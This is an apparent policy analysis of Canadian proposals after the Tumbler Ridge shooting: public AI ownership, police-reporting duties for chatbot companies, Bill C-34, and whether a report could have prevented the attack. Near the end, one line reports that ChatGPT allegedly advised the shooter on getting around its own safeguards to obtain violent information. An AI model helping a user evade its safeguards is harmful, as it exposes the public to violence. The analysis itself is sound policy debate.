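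The reply is sound, but it applies to private chatbots too, because Parliament can also order companies to keep logs and hand them over. Public ownership would mainly remove a company that could resist such an order by challenging it in court, complaining to the press or leaving the country. A department could not sue its own government, and its staff would normally carry out the order. An arm's-length operator with its own lawyers and a statutory duty to protect its users would keep some of that ability to resist.

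### How a government could steer the answers

Whoever controls a model can influence what it tells people. A government could choose the documents the model learns from, or train it afterwards to prefer some answers to others. If it also ran the service, it could add hidden instructions to every conversation or block certain topics with a filter.

Publishing the parameters would expose only some of the steering. Outsiders could test a copy of the model for a slant from its training, although they might miss a subtle one. The copy would not include the instructions and filters added by the hosted service. Users of the official website might never know these existed, though anyone running the model at home could leave them out. Open parameters therefore protect against steering best when people can run the model somewhere other than the official service.

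Whether a Canadian government would do any of this is what Hannaford's precedents are supposed to settle.

### The Online Streaming Act

The 2023 Online Streaming Act amended the Broadcasting Act to bring services such as Netflix, YouTube and Spotify under the CRTC. Hannaford writes that it lets the regulator "influence algorithms" and the "discoverability" of content, meaning how easily people come across it. The Government of Canada's *Broadcasting Act* (1991) allows orders about the discoverability of Canadian programs but forbids any that would require "a specific computer algorithm or source code". It also does not let the CRTC demand data that could identify individual viewers.

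The ban on prescribing an algorithm is narrow. In 2022 Ian Scott, then the CRTC's chair, told a Senate committee that the regulator would not want to manipulate algorithms itself but might tell a platform to do so "to produce particular outcomes", Global News reported. That November, according to Global News, he told the same committee that critics had taken his comments "out of context" and that the bill would not lead to the CRTC mandating specific algorithms. Both statements can be true, because a regulator can require that more Canadian songs reach listeners while leaving the code to the platform. Hannaford's word "influence" is therefore fair. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a critic of the bill, drew the same conclusion at the time, arguing in *In His Own Words* (2022) that the CRTC had "enormous power to influence outcomes".

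He overstates how far the CRTC has used this power. He writes that online streaming services must "air mandatory levels" of Canadian content, but its main demands on them have been about spending, and the courts and the government have delayed those. On 21 May, two weeks after his report, the CRTC (2026) published its framework for discoverability. It defined content as discoverable if audiences can get it and see it, even when they aren't looking for it, but called standard requirements or targets "premature". Each service will instead make its own commitments, which the CRTC will later turn into binding conditions. Mondaq's *A Stream of New Policies*, a law firm's note, confirms that the decision imposed no immediate obligations. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules* that the regulator said in August it would go ahead despite American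 opposition.

The Act shows that Ottawa will use its power to have Canadians see more Canadian work. A state-run model might well be given similar cultural goals, such as recommending Canadian novels first or answering in Quebec French. That would be a real bias, but very different from favouring the governing party. The CRTC must publish its proposed orders and hear objections, and the Act must be interpreted consistently with freedom of expression and programming independence. An official adjusting a chatbot's hidden instructions would have no such duties unless Parliament created them.

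The CBC, the public broadcaster, would be a closer precedent. It produces content with public money, and the Broadcasting Act guarantees its journalistic independence. Hannaford compares public AI to the CBC early in his report but offers no evidence about whether governments have managed to slant its coverage. He had material to draw on, since critics and defenders of the CBC have argued about its bias for decades.

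### The Online News Act

The Online News Act, also from 2023, required Google and Meta to pay publishers when their platforms linked to news. Google agreed to pay $100 million a year. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, instead removed news from both in Canada. Hannaford writes that "thanks to" the Act, Meta no longer lets Canadians post links to news stories. The Act did prompt the block, but Meta chose to impose it, and the government wanted the opposite.

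He is right that the government kept the law despite pressure, although its commitment has weakened since. In *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), the union Unifor objects to reports that Ottawa was close to exempting Meta before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026), on the blog MediaPolicy.ca, quotes the culture minister, Marc Miller, conceding that the news and streaming laws "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would". In early November, Ottawa and Meta were holding preliminary talks and the block was still in place, according to *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026). Meta called the return of news "very likely", according to MobileSyrup's *Meta says news 'very likely' to return to its platforms in Canada* (2026).

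This episode shows that a costly rule can lead a foreign company to withdraw a service from Canadians, and an AI company might react to a strict reporting duty in the same way. It doesn't support the claim that a state-run model would be biased. If anything, it supports Sanders and Schneier's worry about Canada depending on American companies, since one such company removed news from two of the country's main social networks.

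### The frozen bank accounts

Hannaford's most serious example is the 2022 measures against the Freedom Convoy. He writes that donating to a peaceful protest was "perfectly legal" but led to financial surveillance and frozen accounts. On 14 February 2022 the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. Its regulations required banks to freeze accounts "without judicial authorization", according to *Carney government asks Supreme Court of Canada to overturn Emergencies Act ruling* by the Canadian Constitution Foundation, one of the groups that challenged the measures in court. The regulations also forced the disclosure of financial information, according to Law360 Canada's *DIVISION OF POWERS* (2026).

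The claim about donors is doubtful. The RCMP said that month that it had never given banks a list of donors, and had passed on only the names of protest "influencers" and of the owners or drivers of vehicles that stayed at the protest. Donors still had reason to fear the emergency measures, which banned support for participants. The word "peaceful" also omits that trucks had blocked several border crossings and central Ottawa.

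Official judgments of the government's decision have differed, as Bronskill (2026) summarizes in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*. A public inquiry concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the legal standard. In January 2024, Federal Court judge Richard Mosley found that there had been no national emergency to justify using the Emergencies Act. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. According to the Justice Centre's own statement in Canada Free Press, *Justice Centre disappointed Supreme Court will hear Emergencies Act appeal*, the courts also found unjustified infringements of free expression and of the protection against unreasonable search. The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal, so the rulings may not be final.

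This is good evidence that a Canadian government under pressure may take financial data without a judge's approval and lose in court afterwards. The delay matters as much as the result, because the first ruling took almost two years and the government lifted the emergency after nine days. Unlike an account freeze, the loss of privacy can't be reversed once an official has read someone's private conversations.

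The bank example is much weaker evidence against public ownership. The banks were privately owned, and that did not protect their customers. The government could have sent a similar order to OpenAI. It would have been easier for a department that held its own logs to act, since no outside company would have known about it.

The case also offers a realistic test of bias. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot run by a federal department whether the government acted lawfully in 2022. An accurate answer in December 2026 would be that two courts have ruled against the government, an inquiry sided with it, and the Supreme Court has yet to decide the appeal. The government, which is a party to that appeal, could slant the answer without making the chatbot lie. It could train the chatbot to begin with the inquiry and mention the rulings only briefly, and most readers would not notice.

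### Whether governments or companies are more accountable

In *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, Sanders and Schneier complain that corporations make important decisions about AI "in secret", and they expect public agencies to do better. Hannaford calls that expectation unsubstantiated and points to recent federal bills that, by his account, would let the state demand data and keep the demand secret. At least on privacy, his recommendation against public ownership depends on companies being more accountable than public agencies, or something close to that, though he does not claim they are.

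Brandusescu (2025), in *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI*, gives reasons to doubt both sides. She argues that companies "should not be assumed trustworthy by default", whatever ethical principles they adopt. She also criticizes Ottawa for exempting free trials of AI software from its normal purchasing rules, and recommends a public register of these trials. In her main example of both problems, the federal government announced a $240 million investment in Cohere without limiting the partnerships that companies it supports may enter, and Cohere launched one with the American defence contractor Palantir the same month. This failure to supervise a private company suggests that the government might also supervise its own chatbot badly.

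Canadians can hold their government accountable by voting it out, challenging it under the Charter, and filing access-to-information requests with its departments. They can't do this with OpenAI, and they learned how it had handled the shooter's account from a newspaper. But being able to leave is also a form of accountability, and Canadians can stop using ChatGPT much more easily than they can stop dealing with their government. If private chatbots were still available, anyone who distrusted a public one could avoid it, unless a department made its chatbot the only practical way to claim a benefit or ask about a tax bill. Hannaford's privacy argument is strongest for such services, because people would have to give the chatbot personal details under their own names.

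He also recommends requiring warrants for all state access to personal data. If that rule applied to a public chatbot, police could no longer get anyone's logs through a written request under the Privacy Act and would have to persuade a judge first. The rule would not prevent biased answers, and a later Parliament could repeal it. But it would answer much of his argument about monitoring without ruling out public ownership, which he recommends against separately.

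## Requiring AI companies to report users to police

A reporting duty would leave ChatGPT privately owned but change who decides when to report its users to police. In June 2025 OpenAI made that decision alone, under a rule it had written and that no Canadian regulator knew about. Each proposal after the shooting would have taken part of the decision away from the company. The mildest would have OpenAI publish its rule or let Canadian experts help apply it. The strictest would have Parliament set a legal minimum for reporting, or courts make companies pay damages for failing to report.

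### OpenAI's old and revised thresholds

OpenAI's reviewers see only the accounts that its software flags, so a reporting duty that applied only to the reviewers would miss any user who fell below the software's own threshold for flagging.

In a letter to the AI minister, O'Leary described the escalation threshold the reviewers used in June 2025 as "credible and imminent planning". *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the company's standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The second version is broader, since somebody can be dangerous without having planned anything, but both required the danger to be credible and imminent.

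Hannaford quotes the second version correctly in the body of his report, but his executive summary gives it as "imminent danger" or "credible risk of serious physical harm". The correct wording joins the two conditions with "and", so OpenAI could ban a user it considered a credible threat and still not call the police if the danger wasn't imminent. Under the summary's wording, a credible risk alone would have met the threshold.

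The revised threshold requires less evidence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, details the reviewers had presumably looked for before. The risk must still be imminent, but she also wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025, in which the company says it identified no imminent planning. Its reviewers can apparently now infer from the way a user talks that violence is close, even without a plan or a date.

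It is unclear when the rule changed. In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI when the changes took effect, but OpenAI did not answer. If the changes came before the attack, OpenAI already had a rule under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar, but had not reviewed the accounts it had already banned. If they came afterwards, OpenAI lowered its threshold for reporting under public pressure, without any new law.

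### Published rules and Canadian reviewers

Michael Geist wants companies to disclose more about how they make these decisions. In March, he argued in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 259* that Canada should start thinking about an "AI Transparency Act" because neither the earlier Online Harms Act nor current models for AI legislation suited the problem. If companies had to publish their escalation thresholds, outsiders could object to a bad one before anybody got hurt. But a careful attacker could also learn what to leave out of a chat, which is a reason to publish the general standard and keep the detection methods secret.

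On 4 March Evan Solomon, the AI minister, went beyond asking for disclosure and told Sam Altman that Canadian experts needed to assess flagged conversations and help decide which should go to the police. Solomon said afterwards that Altman had agreed to bring Canadian specialists in mental health and law into the OpenAI office that assesses threats. These experts would add local knowledge as OpenAI's advisers, but if they reported to Ottawa, the state would be reading private chats.

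Solomon also wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Hannaford mentions the demand for Canadian experts but not this one, which would have supported his argument better. A minister was asking a private company to consider giving the police more of its users' conversations, without a judge's approval or a statute that required it.

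### A legal minimum and lawsuits over silence

Premier David Eby wanted Parliament to set a legal minimum threshold for reporting users to police. He said this would put the protection of children and the community before "the interests of shareholders". The same minimum would apply to every company the law covered, so a user banned by OpenAI could not move to one of them with laxer rules. Sean Fraser, the federal justice minister, also threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

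Canada already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. That material is illegal in itself, so a reviewer can often recognize it without knowing what the user intends. But most chats about violence are legal, and a reviewer has to guess what the user will do next. Experts interviewed for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urged caution about forcing companies to report content that is disturbing but legal.

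A negligence suit needs no new statute, and the family of Maya Gebala, one of the child victims, has filed one against OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. Hannaford quotes their claim that ChatGPT was the shooter's "trusted confidante, collaborator, ally, and friend" and that she used it as a kind of therapist. His text identifies the family correctly, but his footnote wrongly attributes the claim to "Van Rootselaar's family", meaning the shooter's relatives.

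The comparison with a therapist has a legal purpose, because courts have sometimes accepted that professionals may break a confidence to protect others. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist disclose what an accused man had told him because the man posed a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group. The Gebalas want a court to go beyond permission and hold that OpenAI had a duty to disclose.

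The duty they describe is narrower than Hannaford suggests. It covers "clear and imminent risks of serious bodily harm or death" to people whom the company could identify "with reasonable specificity". OpenAI's own threshold didn't require identifiable targets. To win under this wording, the family would have to show that the chats revealed an imminent danger to particular people. OpenAI says it identified no credible and imminent planning.

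Many more claims followed in the United States. Families of victims had already filed seven lawsuits in northern California when 30 new plaintiffs, including school staff and students, announced theirs in September, as Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September. It is seeking money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and an order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. If the judge granted that order, an American court might set the threshold that Eby had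 asked Ottawa to legislate.

OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers say any such case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motions by early December.

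Liability could put more pressure on companies than a legal minimum would. A statute can specify in advance which chats a company must report, but in a negligence case, the court already knows what the user went on to do when it decides whether the company should have reported a chat. The damages might also far exceed a regulator's fine.

### Why Hannaford expects companies to over-report

Hannaford argues that a reporting duty would lead companies to report too much. The state would define which chats the police should review, but companies could not be sure how a regulator would judge a borderline case. They would therefore hand over anything that raised "even the remotest suspicion", including private conversations that had nothing to do with crime, without a police request or a warrant. In his words, AI companies would be "deputized" as intermediaries in state surveillance. He accepts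 that the threat to privacy would be smaller than under state ownership.

Simple arithmetic supports him. A company that cared only about money would report a chat whenever the chance of an attack, multiplied by the cost of not reporting it, was greater than the cost of reporting. Suppose a report takes $200 of staff time and a missed attack brings a $10 million penalty. The company would then report any chat with more than a 1-in-50,000 chance of leading to an attack, and nearly all its reports would be false alarms. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, because a wrongly reported user may never find out and so can't complain.

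Lawmakers could reduce the imbalance by penalizing reckless reports or by protecting companies that follow a reasonable procedure. Companies also have a commercial reason to limit their reports, since customers may leave a chatbot that reports them too readily. Hannaford offers no evidence of how companies have behaved under any existing reporting law, including Canada's law on child sexual abuse material. His prediction is plausible, but he gives no way to judge how large the effect would be.

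Geist shares the worry but sees more of the danger in monitoring by the companies themselves. In his op-ed, he warned that making AI companies liable for reporting their users would undermine privacy and encourage "heightened corporate surveillance". A company would have to read more chats to report more of them, so even users it never reported would lose privacy. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google "actively monitor emails and report on them".

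Two advocates of regulation also opposed centring the response on police reports. Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes, of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, sent ministers a memo two weeks after the shooting. Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that mandatory reporting would require companies to "surveil and disclose private user interactions" on a scale that fits poorly with the Charter. They also argued that reporting would come too late, because it works only once harm is close.

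Owen and Hayes still thought OpenAI should not decide alone when to report users to police. The company had argued that "over-enforcement" could hurt young people if, for example, police turned up at their homes unannounced. Owen and Hayes called the concern "not entirely unreasonable" but wanted a public regulator to set the terms of that trade-off. If Canada had had such a regulator, they argued, the government would already have known OpenAI's threshold, and Solomon would not have had to summon its executives to find out. They proposed risk assessments, published plans for reducing those risks, protections for minors and penalties for companies that did not comply.

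Their proposal weakens Hannaford's claim that regulation leads towards surveillance, because a regulator could examine a company's safety procedures without seeing any user's name or messages. Hannaford's argument is much stronger against requiring companies to hand over chats than against requiring them to explain how they handle chats.

### What Bill C-34 would require

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, five weeks after Hannaford's report (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, describes the bill as among the first Canadian statutes to place safety duties directly on chatbot operators.

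Section 51 would require a chatbot to break off immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to harm themselves, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would also have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service with a person available at that moment. If a teenager wrote that he was going to shoot his classmates, the chatbot would have to stop helping him and might give him the number of a crisis line. He could ignore the number, and section 51 would not require the company to tell anyone.

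Section 58 would require each operator to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission. The plan would have to disclose the criteria and processes, "if any", the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It would also have to give the number of notifications, the police forces that received them and the circumstances of each. Operators would have to publish the plan without those circumstances or anything else about the notifications that could prejudice an investigation. They could also leave out confidential technical information, which a company might try to use as a reason to withhold parts of its criteria.

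This is close to what Owen and Hayes proposed. A sharp rise in the yearly or periodic counts of notifications after the law took effect would also support Hannaford's prediction. But the bill doesn't require companies to say how many reports were groundless, so the counts would not show how much of a rise was over-reporting.

Section 17 comes closest to a reporting duty. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP, and on what information to include. These would concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That is a low bar, because the company would only need grounds to suspect that a risk exists. The Commission could still recommend reporting only the more serious cases. The thresholds under discussion compare as follows:

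| Rule | How strong the signs must be | How soon | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Credible | Imminent | Other people |
| OpenAI, revised | Credible, even without a stated target, means or timing | Imminent | Other people |
| Duty claimed by the Gebalas | Clear | Imminent | Identifiable individuals |
| Content covered by Bill C-34's guidelines | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk | No time limit | Any other person |

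A company that broke the Act or its regulations could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 percent of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. A company that disobeyed a Commission order, or obstructed or misled the Commission, could face a fine of up to $20 million or 5 percent of revenue. A company could defend itself by showing it had exercised due diligence.

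The bill does not require companies to report dangerous users, so none of these penalties applies merely because a company failed to report one. The guidelines are advice, and the bill does not list ignoring them as a violation. It also has no specific penalty for reporting too many users.

### The dispute over what the bill would do

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but objected that it lacks a requirement for AI companies to report violent content to police, which the province had asked for after Tumbler Ridge. Culture minister Marc Miller told her the government wanted guidelines instead, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

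Luke Neilson, vice-president of the Justice Centre, thinks companies will send chats to the police anyway. In his Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that companies facing unclear obligations and large penalties will escalate "false positives" out of caution. He also expects them to take section 58 as encouragement to contact the police, because it makes them disclose their criteria for doing so.

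Sharma is right about the text, and Neilson misreads part of it. Neilson writes that section 51 requires services to refer conversations to crisis services, which he suggests might include the RCMP. The bill requires them to direct the user to a crisis service, so a suicidal person would be told how to reach help without the transcript being sent to the helpline. The penalties Neilson cites could apply to a company whose chatbot failed to break off the conversation, but sending the transcript to the police would not fix that failure.

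His point about monitoring is better, because a company can't interrupt every user who expresses violent intentions unless software checks every message. Under section 12, operators don't have to search proactively for "harmful content", but section 51 would still require software to recognize a user's intentions. A chatbot already processes every message to answer it, so this check need not involve a human reader or a permanent copy. The loss of privacy would depend on what the company stored and who could see it.

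Other parts of the bill support the Justice Centre's fears better than Neilson's reading of section 51 does, because they could let a federal agency obtain private conversations without a police report. Section 25 would require operators to keep the records needed to show compliance, which might include interrupted chats. Under section 80, the Commission's inspectors could demand any information they considered necessary to check compliance. They would not need a warrant to do so, though they would need one to enter a company's premises without consent. If users' chats reached the Commission, it would have to treat them as confidential if the company had promised the user confidentiality, but it could still disclose them in some circumstances if it decided that this was in the public interest.

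A future Commission might also try to use section 52 to require reports to the police without a new vote in Parliament. That section would let the Commission make binding regulations on how chatbot companies must respond when users express violent intentions. A company could object that Parliament had set out a separate process for considering a duty to report. The Commission would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner before issuing its guidelines on contacting the RCMP, but no equally firm requirement applies to regulations under section 52.

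The bill also protects chatbot users less than people who message each other. Private messages on social media are exempt from its duties, but conversations with a chatbot are not. Under the main duty to reduce exposure to harmful content, social media companies need not take measures that unreasonably limit users' expression. The part on chatbots has no such clause. In a blog post in March, Geist predicted that extending the Online Harms Act to chatbots would mean dismantling privacy safeguards that the government added after criticism of an earlier proposal. His prediction has come only partly true, because Bill C-34 keeps the general rule against requiring proactive searches.

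The RCMP guidelines could matter most in court. If they recommended reporting a certain kind of chat and a company didn't report it, a victim's lawyer could cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The company might then face large damages, even though the bill sets no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. This is the strongest argument for Hannaford's prediction, and it depends as much on the lawsuits as on the bill.

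Hannaford wrote a second report in August, on Bill C-34 itself. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms summarizes its findings in a news release, *New Justice Centre report urges Parliament to reject Bill C-34*. The release warns that chatbots would have to break off any exchange "about self-harm or serious violence", and that they "may escalate" such chats to the police or a crisis service. The word "about" overstates the bill's reach, because section 51 depends on what the user says they intend to do. A student asking why school shootings happen would not meet that test, although poorly designed software might interrupt her anyway. "May escalate" is accurate, but companies can already choose to do this.

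The release also objects that the bill would leave 50 major decisions to cabinet and the Commission. That criticism is fair for chatbots, since nobody yet knows what the guidelines or the section 52 regulations will contain. But Neilson goes too far when he writes that the bill identifies no constraints on the Commission's power to define new kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour. Section 18 requires the Commission to consider freedom of expression and privacy, and the Commission must also publish draft regulations and hear objections.

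The justice minister must publish a Charter statement for every government bill, setting out the rights it may affect. The statement for this bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), is dated 19 October and includes freedom of expression and section 8 among those rights. The government thus accepts that the bill raises a question about unreasonable search, but it does not concede that the bill violates the Charter, which permits reasonable limits on rights. The statement is also not a legal opinion that the bill is constitutional.

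### The bill's progress by December 2026

MPs debated the bill in October and sent it to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December only one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller mentioned Tumbler Ridge in his testimony and said repeatedly that he was open to amendments. The government has a majority, so any change Sharma or the Justice Centre wants will probably need Miller's support. The main disputes have been over the ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate.

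Even if the bill passes, guidelines on contacting the police could take a long time because the Commission does not exist yet. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who cited the government's estimate that it would take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and have it issue rules or guidance. If the bill became law in the spring of 2027, the guidelines might not appear until 2028.

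The bill would also require the minister to order a review of the Act within three years of the relevant section taking effect. The review's report would have to assess, after consultation with the RCMP, how well companies' own reporting measures were working, and recommend whether Parliament should make reporting compulsory. The minister would have up to a year after the review ended to present the report, so the recommendation might not reach Parliament until 2031.

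## Would public ownership or a reporting duty have prevented the attack?

Hannaford writes that the events at Tumbler Ridge "call into question" whether public ownership or a reporting duty would have prevented the attack. He gives two reasons. Eight months passed between the shooter's use of ChatGPT and the attack. The police also knew her already, and by his account they removed guns from her home in 2024 and returned them "less than one month before the shooting".

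British Columbia takes the opposite view in its lawsuit against OpenAI, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as the journalist Brenna Owen (2026) reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Nobody can prove either view, but evidence from the autumn makes it possible to say more than Hannaford could in May.

### What the police knew

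According to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026), the RCMP said after the attack that police had visited Van Rootselaar several times over her mental health and had sometimes taken her into custody for assessment. CTV News reported that they had apprehended her under British Columbia's Mental Health Act. The act lets an officer take someone to a doctor if the person seems to have a mental disorder and is likely to endanger themselves or others. Officers had also seized guns from the family home under the Criminal Code, according to Castanet, a British Columbia news site.

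None of this shows that the police knew of a plan to kill. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) reports that police, in warrant documents released in August, described her as having had mental health problems and a fascination with firearms. But officers wrote those documents after the attack and presented the description as something their investigation had revealed, so it is weak evidence of what they knew in 2025.

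### Which guns the police returned

Hannaford's source for the date of the guns' return is a Globe and Mail story published three days after the attack. RCMP officials were less specific, saying that police had seized the guns "a couple of years ago" and returned them "at a later point in time" after a successful court petition (Global News, 2026).

An American prosecution has since cast doubt on Hannaford's date. In October, US authorities charged James Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state, with conspiring in the murders. *New details in Tumbler Ridge mass shooting fuel calls to ban SKS* (Trinh, 2026) quotes a message from the FBI's complaint that Van Rootselaar allegedly sent him in December 2025 about her SKS, a semi-automatic rifle that is still legal in Canada. She wrote that "the police knocked my SKS sight off zero a lil bit" when they confiscated it, so it was now hitting high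 and to the left. She could hardly have known this unless somebody had fired the rifle after the police gave it back. If the message is genuine, the police had returned the rifle at least 41 days before the attack. They may have returned other guns later, so Hannaford's date could still be right for those.

It is also disputed whether she used a returned gun. B.C. RCMP said in its *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), issued on 13 February, that police had never seized the shotgun it believed she used at home or the main gun it believed she used at the school. It did not know where the main gun came from. Hannaford leaves this out, so his readers will probably assume that she killed people with guns the police had just returned.

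Later documents suggest that Van Rootselaar may have used at least one gun that police had returned. In chats included in the FBI complaint, she allegedly wrote of carrying out her "plan" with an SKS that police had confiscated and then returned, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026). A more recent court filing alleges that the RCMP returned a gun she later used, according to the headline of Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge*.

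These claims might fit with what the RCMP said in February. Officers recovered two guns at the school, and the force's statement covers only the "main" one. But the local paper Tumbler RidgeLines reported that Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's commander in the province, had said police believed the shooter used one gun at the school and one at the house. The RCMP may also have misidentified the guns early on.

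The government has not settled the matter. RCMP commissioner Mike Duheme wrote in September that details of the guns would stay confidential during the investigation (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*). The Canadian Press' *Coroner calls inquest into Tumbler Ridge, B.C., deaths* (2026) reported in March that British Columbia's chief coroner had called an inquest that will consider how the killer got her guns. The inquest does not appear to have produced findings by early December.

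John Carpay, the Justice Centre's president, went further than Hannaford in his Epoch Times column, *Why Nationalized AI Would Be a Disaster for Privacy Rights*. He wrote that the police, not OpenAI, "provided the shooter with firearms", and that they returned the guns "seeing no imminent threat". But the RCMP says the guns went back to their lawful owner after a court petition. Van Rootselaar was still a minor in 2024, and a minor's licence only lets its holder borrow guns. If the recent filing is right, the police did return a gun that she later used. Even then, Carpay's wording leaves out the court and the owner, and the RCMP has not said it returned the guns because it saw no imminent threat.

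### What a report in June 2025 could have changed

A reporting duty would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had flagged the chats and told the police. The police would also have needed to find the report credible and have the legal power to act on it, and their action would have had to prevent an attack eight months later.

OpenAI flagged the chats, and in February it said it would have referred the case to the police under its revised policy. Hannaford cites a Globe and Mail article with this news in its headline, but only to show that the company had changed its policy. He doesn't mention OpenAI's statement when he questions whether regulation would have helped, although it is the best evidence that a different rule would have brought the case to the police.

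OpenAI made that statement with hindsight and under threat of legislation, while the chats were secret. The statement also applies only to OpenAI's new rule. If Parliament had copied the old threshold into law, OpenAI could have made the same decision. A reporting duty would have helped only if it set a lower threshold.

The earlier police contact with the user suggests that a report would have helped, though Hannaford treats it as a reason for doubt. OpenAI's reviewers could see only the chats, but an officer who looked up the user might also have found the mental health visits and the gun seizure, which would have made the chats much more alarming.

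But the officer might not have made the connection. On the day of the attack, police at first believed there were two attackers because Van Rootselaar had used different names, according to CFJC Today, a Kamloops news site. They could also have failed to match a report under an unfamiliar name to her. The content of the chats would also have mattered. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its own safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If so, the chats would have given an officer more reason to worry than violent fiction alone.

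The police could have acted without proof of a crime. Under the Criminal Code, they can ask a judge for a warrant to seize guns from someone who can't safely have them, or seize them without one if waiting would be dangerous. A judge can then bar that person from having guns for up to five years and restrict the guns of anyone who lives with them.

These powers depend on the police applying for a hearing within 30 days of a seizure. Chad Zummack, a retired RCMP officer who specialized in firearms cases, thinks mistakes over seizures and court deadlines could have led to the return of guns that police should have kept, according to CKPG Today's *A warning unheeded* (2026). If he is right, the police might have mishandled a second seizure too.

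Hannaford reasonably doubts that a mental health assessment would still have had an effect eight months later, but those months would also have given the police time to deal with the guns. By Hannaford's dates, the police still held the family's guns in June 2025 and kept them for about another seven months. A report from OpenAI would have given them a reason to oppose returning the guns. The December message suggests the guns may have been returned earlier, in which case the police could have tried to seize them again.

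Bryant told officers that Van Rootselaar stole guns and ammunition from her family's safe and hid them in her room, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026). Trinh reports that the theft happened six months before the attack, which would be about two months after OpenAI banned the account. If the police had emptied the safe in June or July, she couldn't have stolen the guns from it. The FBI also alleges that Van Rootselaar and Bryant discussed the killings for months, so an open investigation might have found their messages. But the RCMP didn't know where the main gun used at the school came from. If she got it elsewhere, emptying the family safe might not have stopped her.

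A report in June 2025 therefore had a real chance of preventing the attack, though nobody can say how large. The province is right that a call "could" have prevented it, but the police would have had to do much more than take the call. Hannaford is right to doubt that a reporting duty would certainly have worked, but his two facts don't show that it would probably have failed.

### Whether a public chatbot would have helped

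His doubt about public ownership is much better founded. Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT, which would still have been available alongside a Canadian public model. To prevent the attack, the public model would have had to exist by the spring of 2025, several months before even Apertus came out, and she would have had to choose it over ChatGPT. Its operator would also have needed a rule for reporting her, which Sanders and Schneier never proposed. Someone considering a massacre has an obvious reason to avoid a government chatbot, especially one known to alert police.

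A ban on private chatbots would push more people towards a public one. Hannaford writes that Ottawa contemplated banning ChatGPT after the shooting, but that ban would have left its competitors and open-weight models available. A public operator might also have influenced private companies by publishing a sensible escalation threshold for them to copy. But this would have been a slow and uncertain way to change what OpenAI did in June 2025, and a law could have done it directly.

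This does little damage to the case for a public model, however, because Sanders and Schneier didn't promise that it would prevent shootings.

### How many reports would be real

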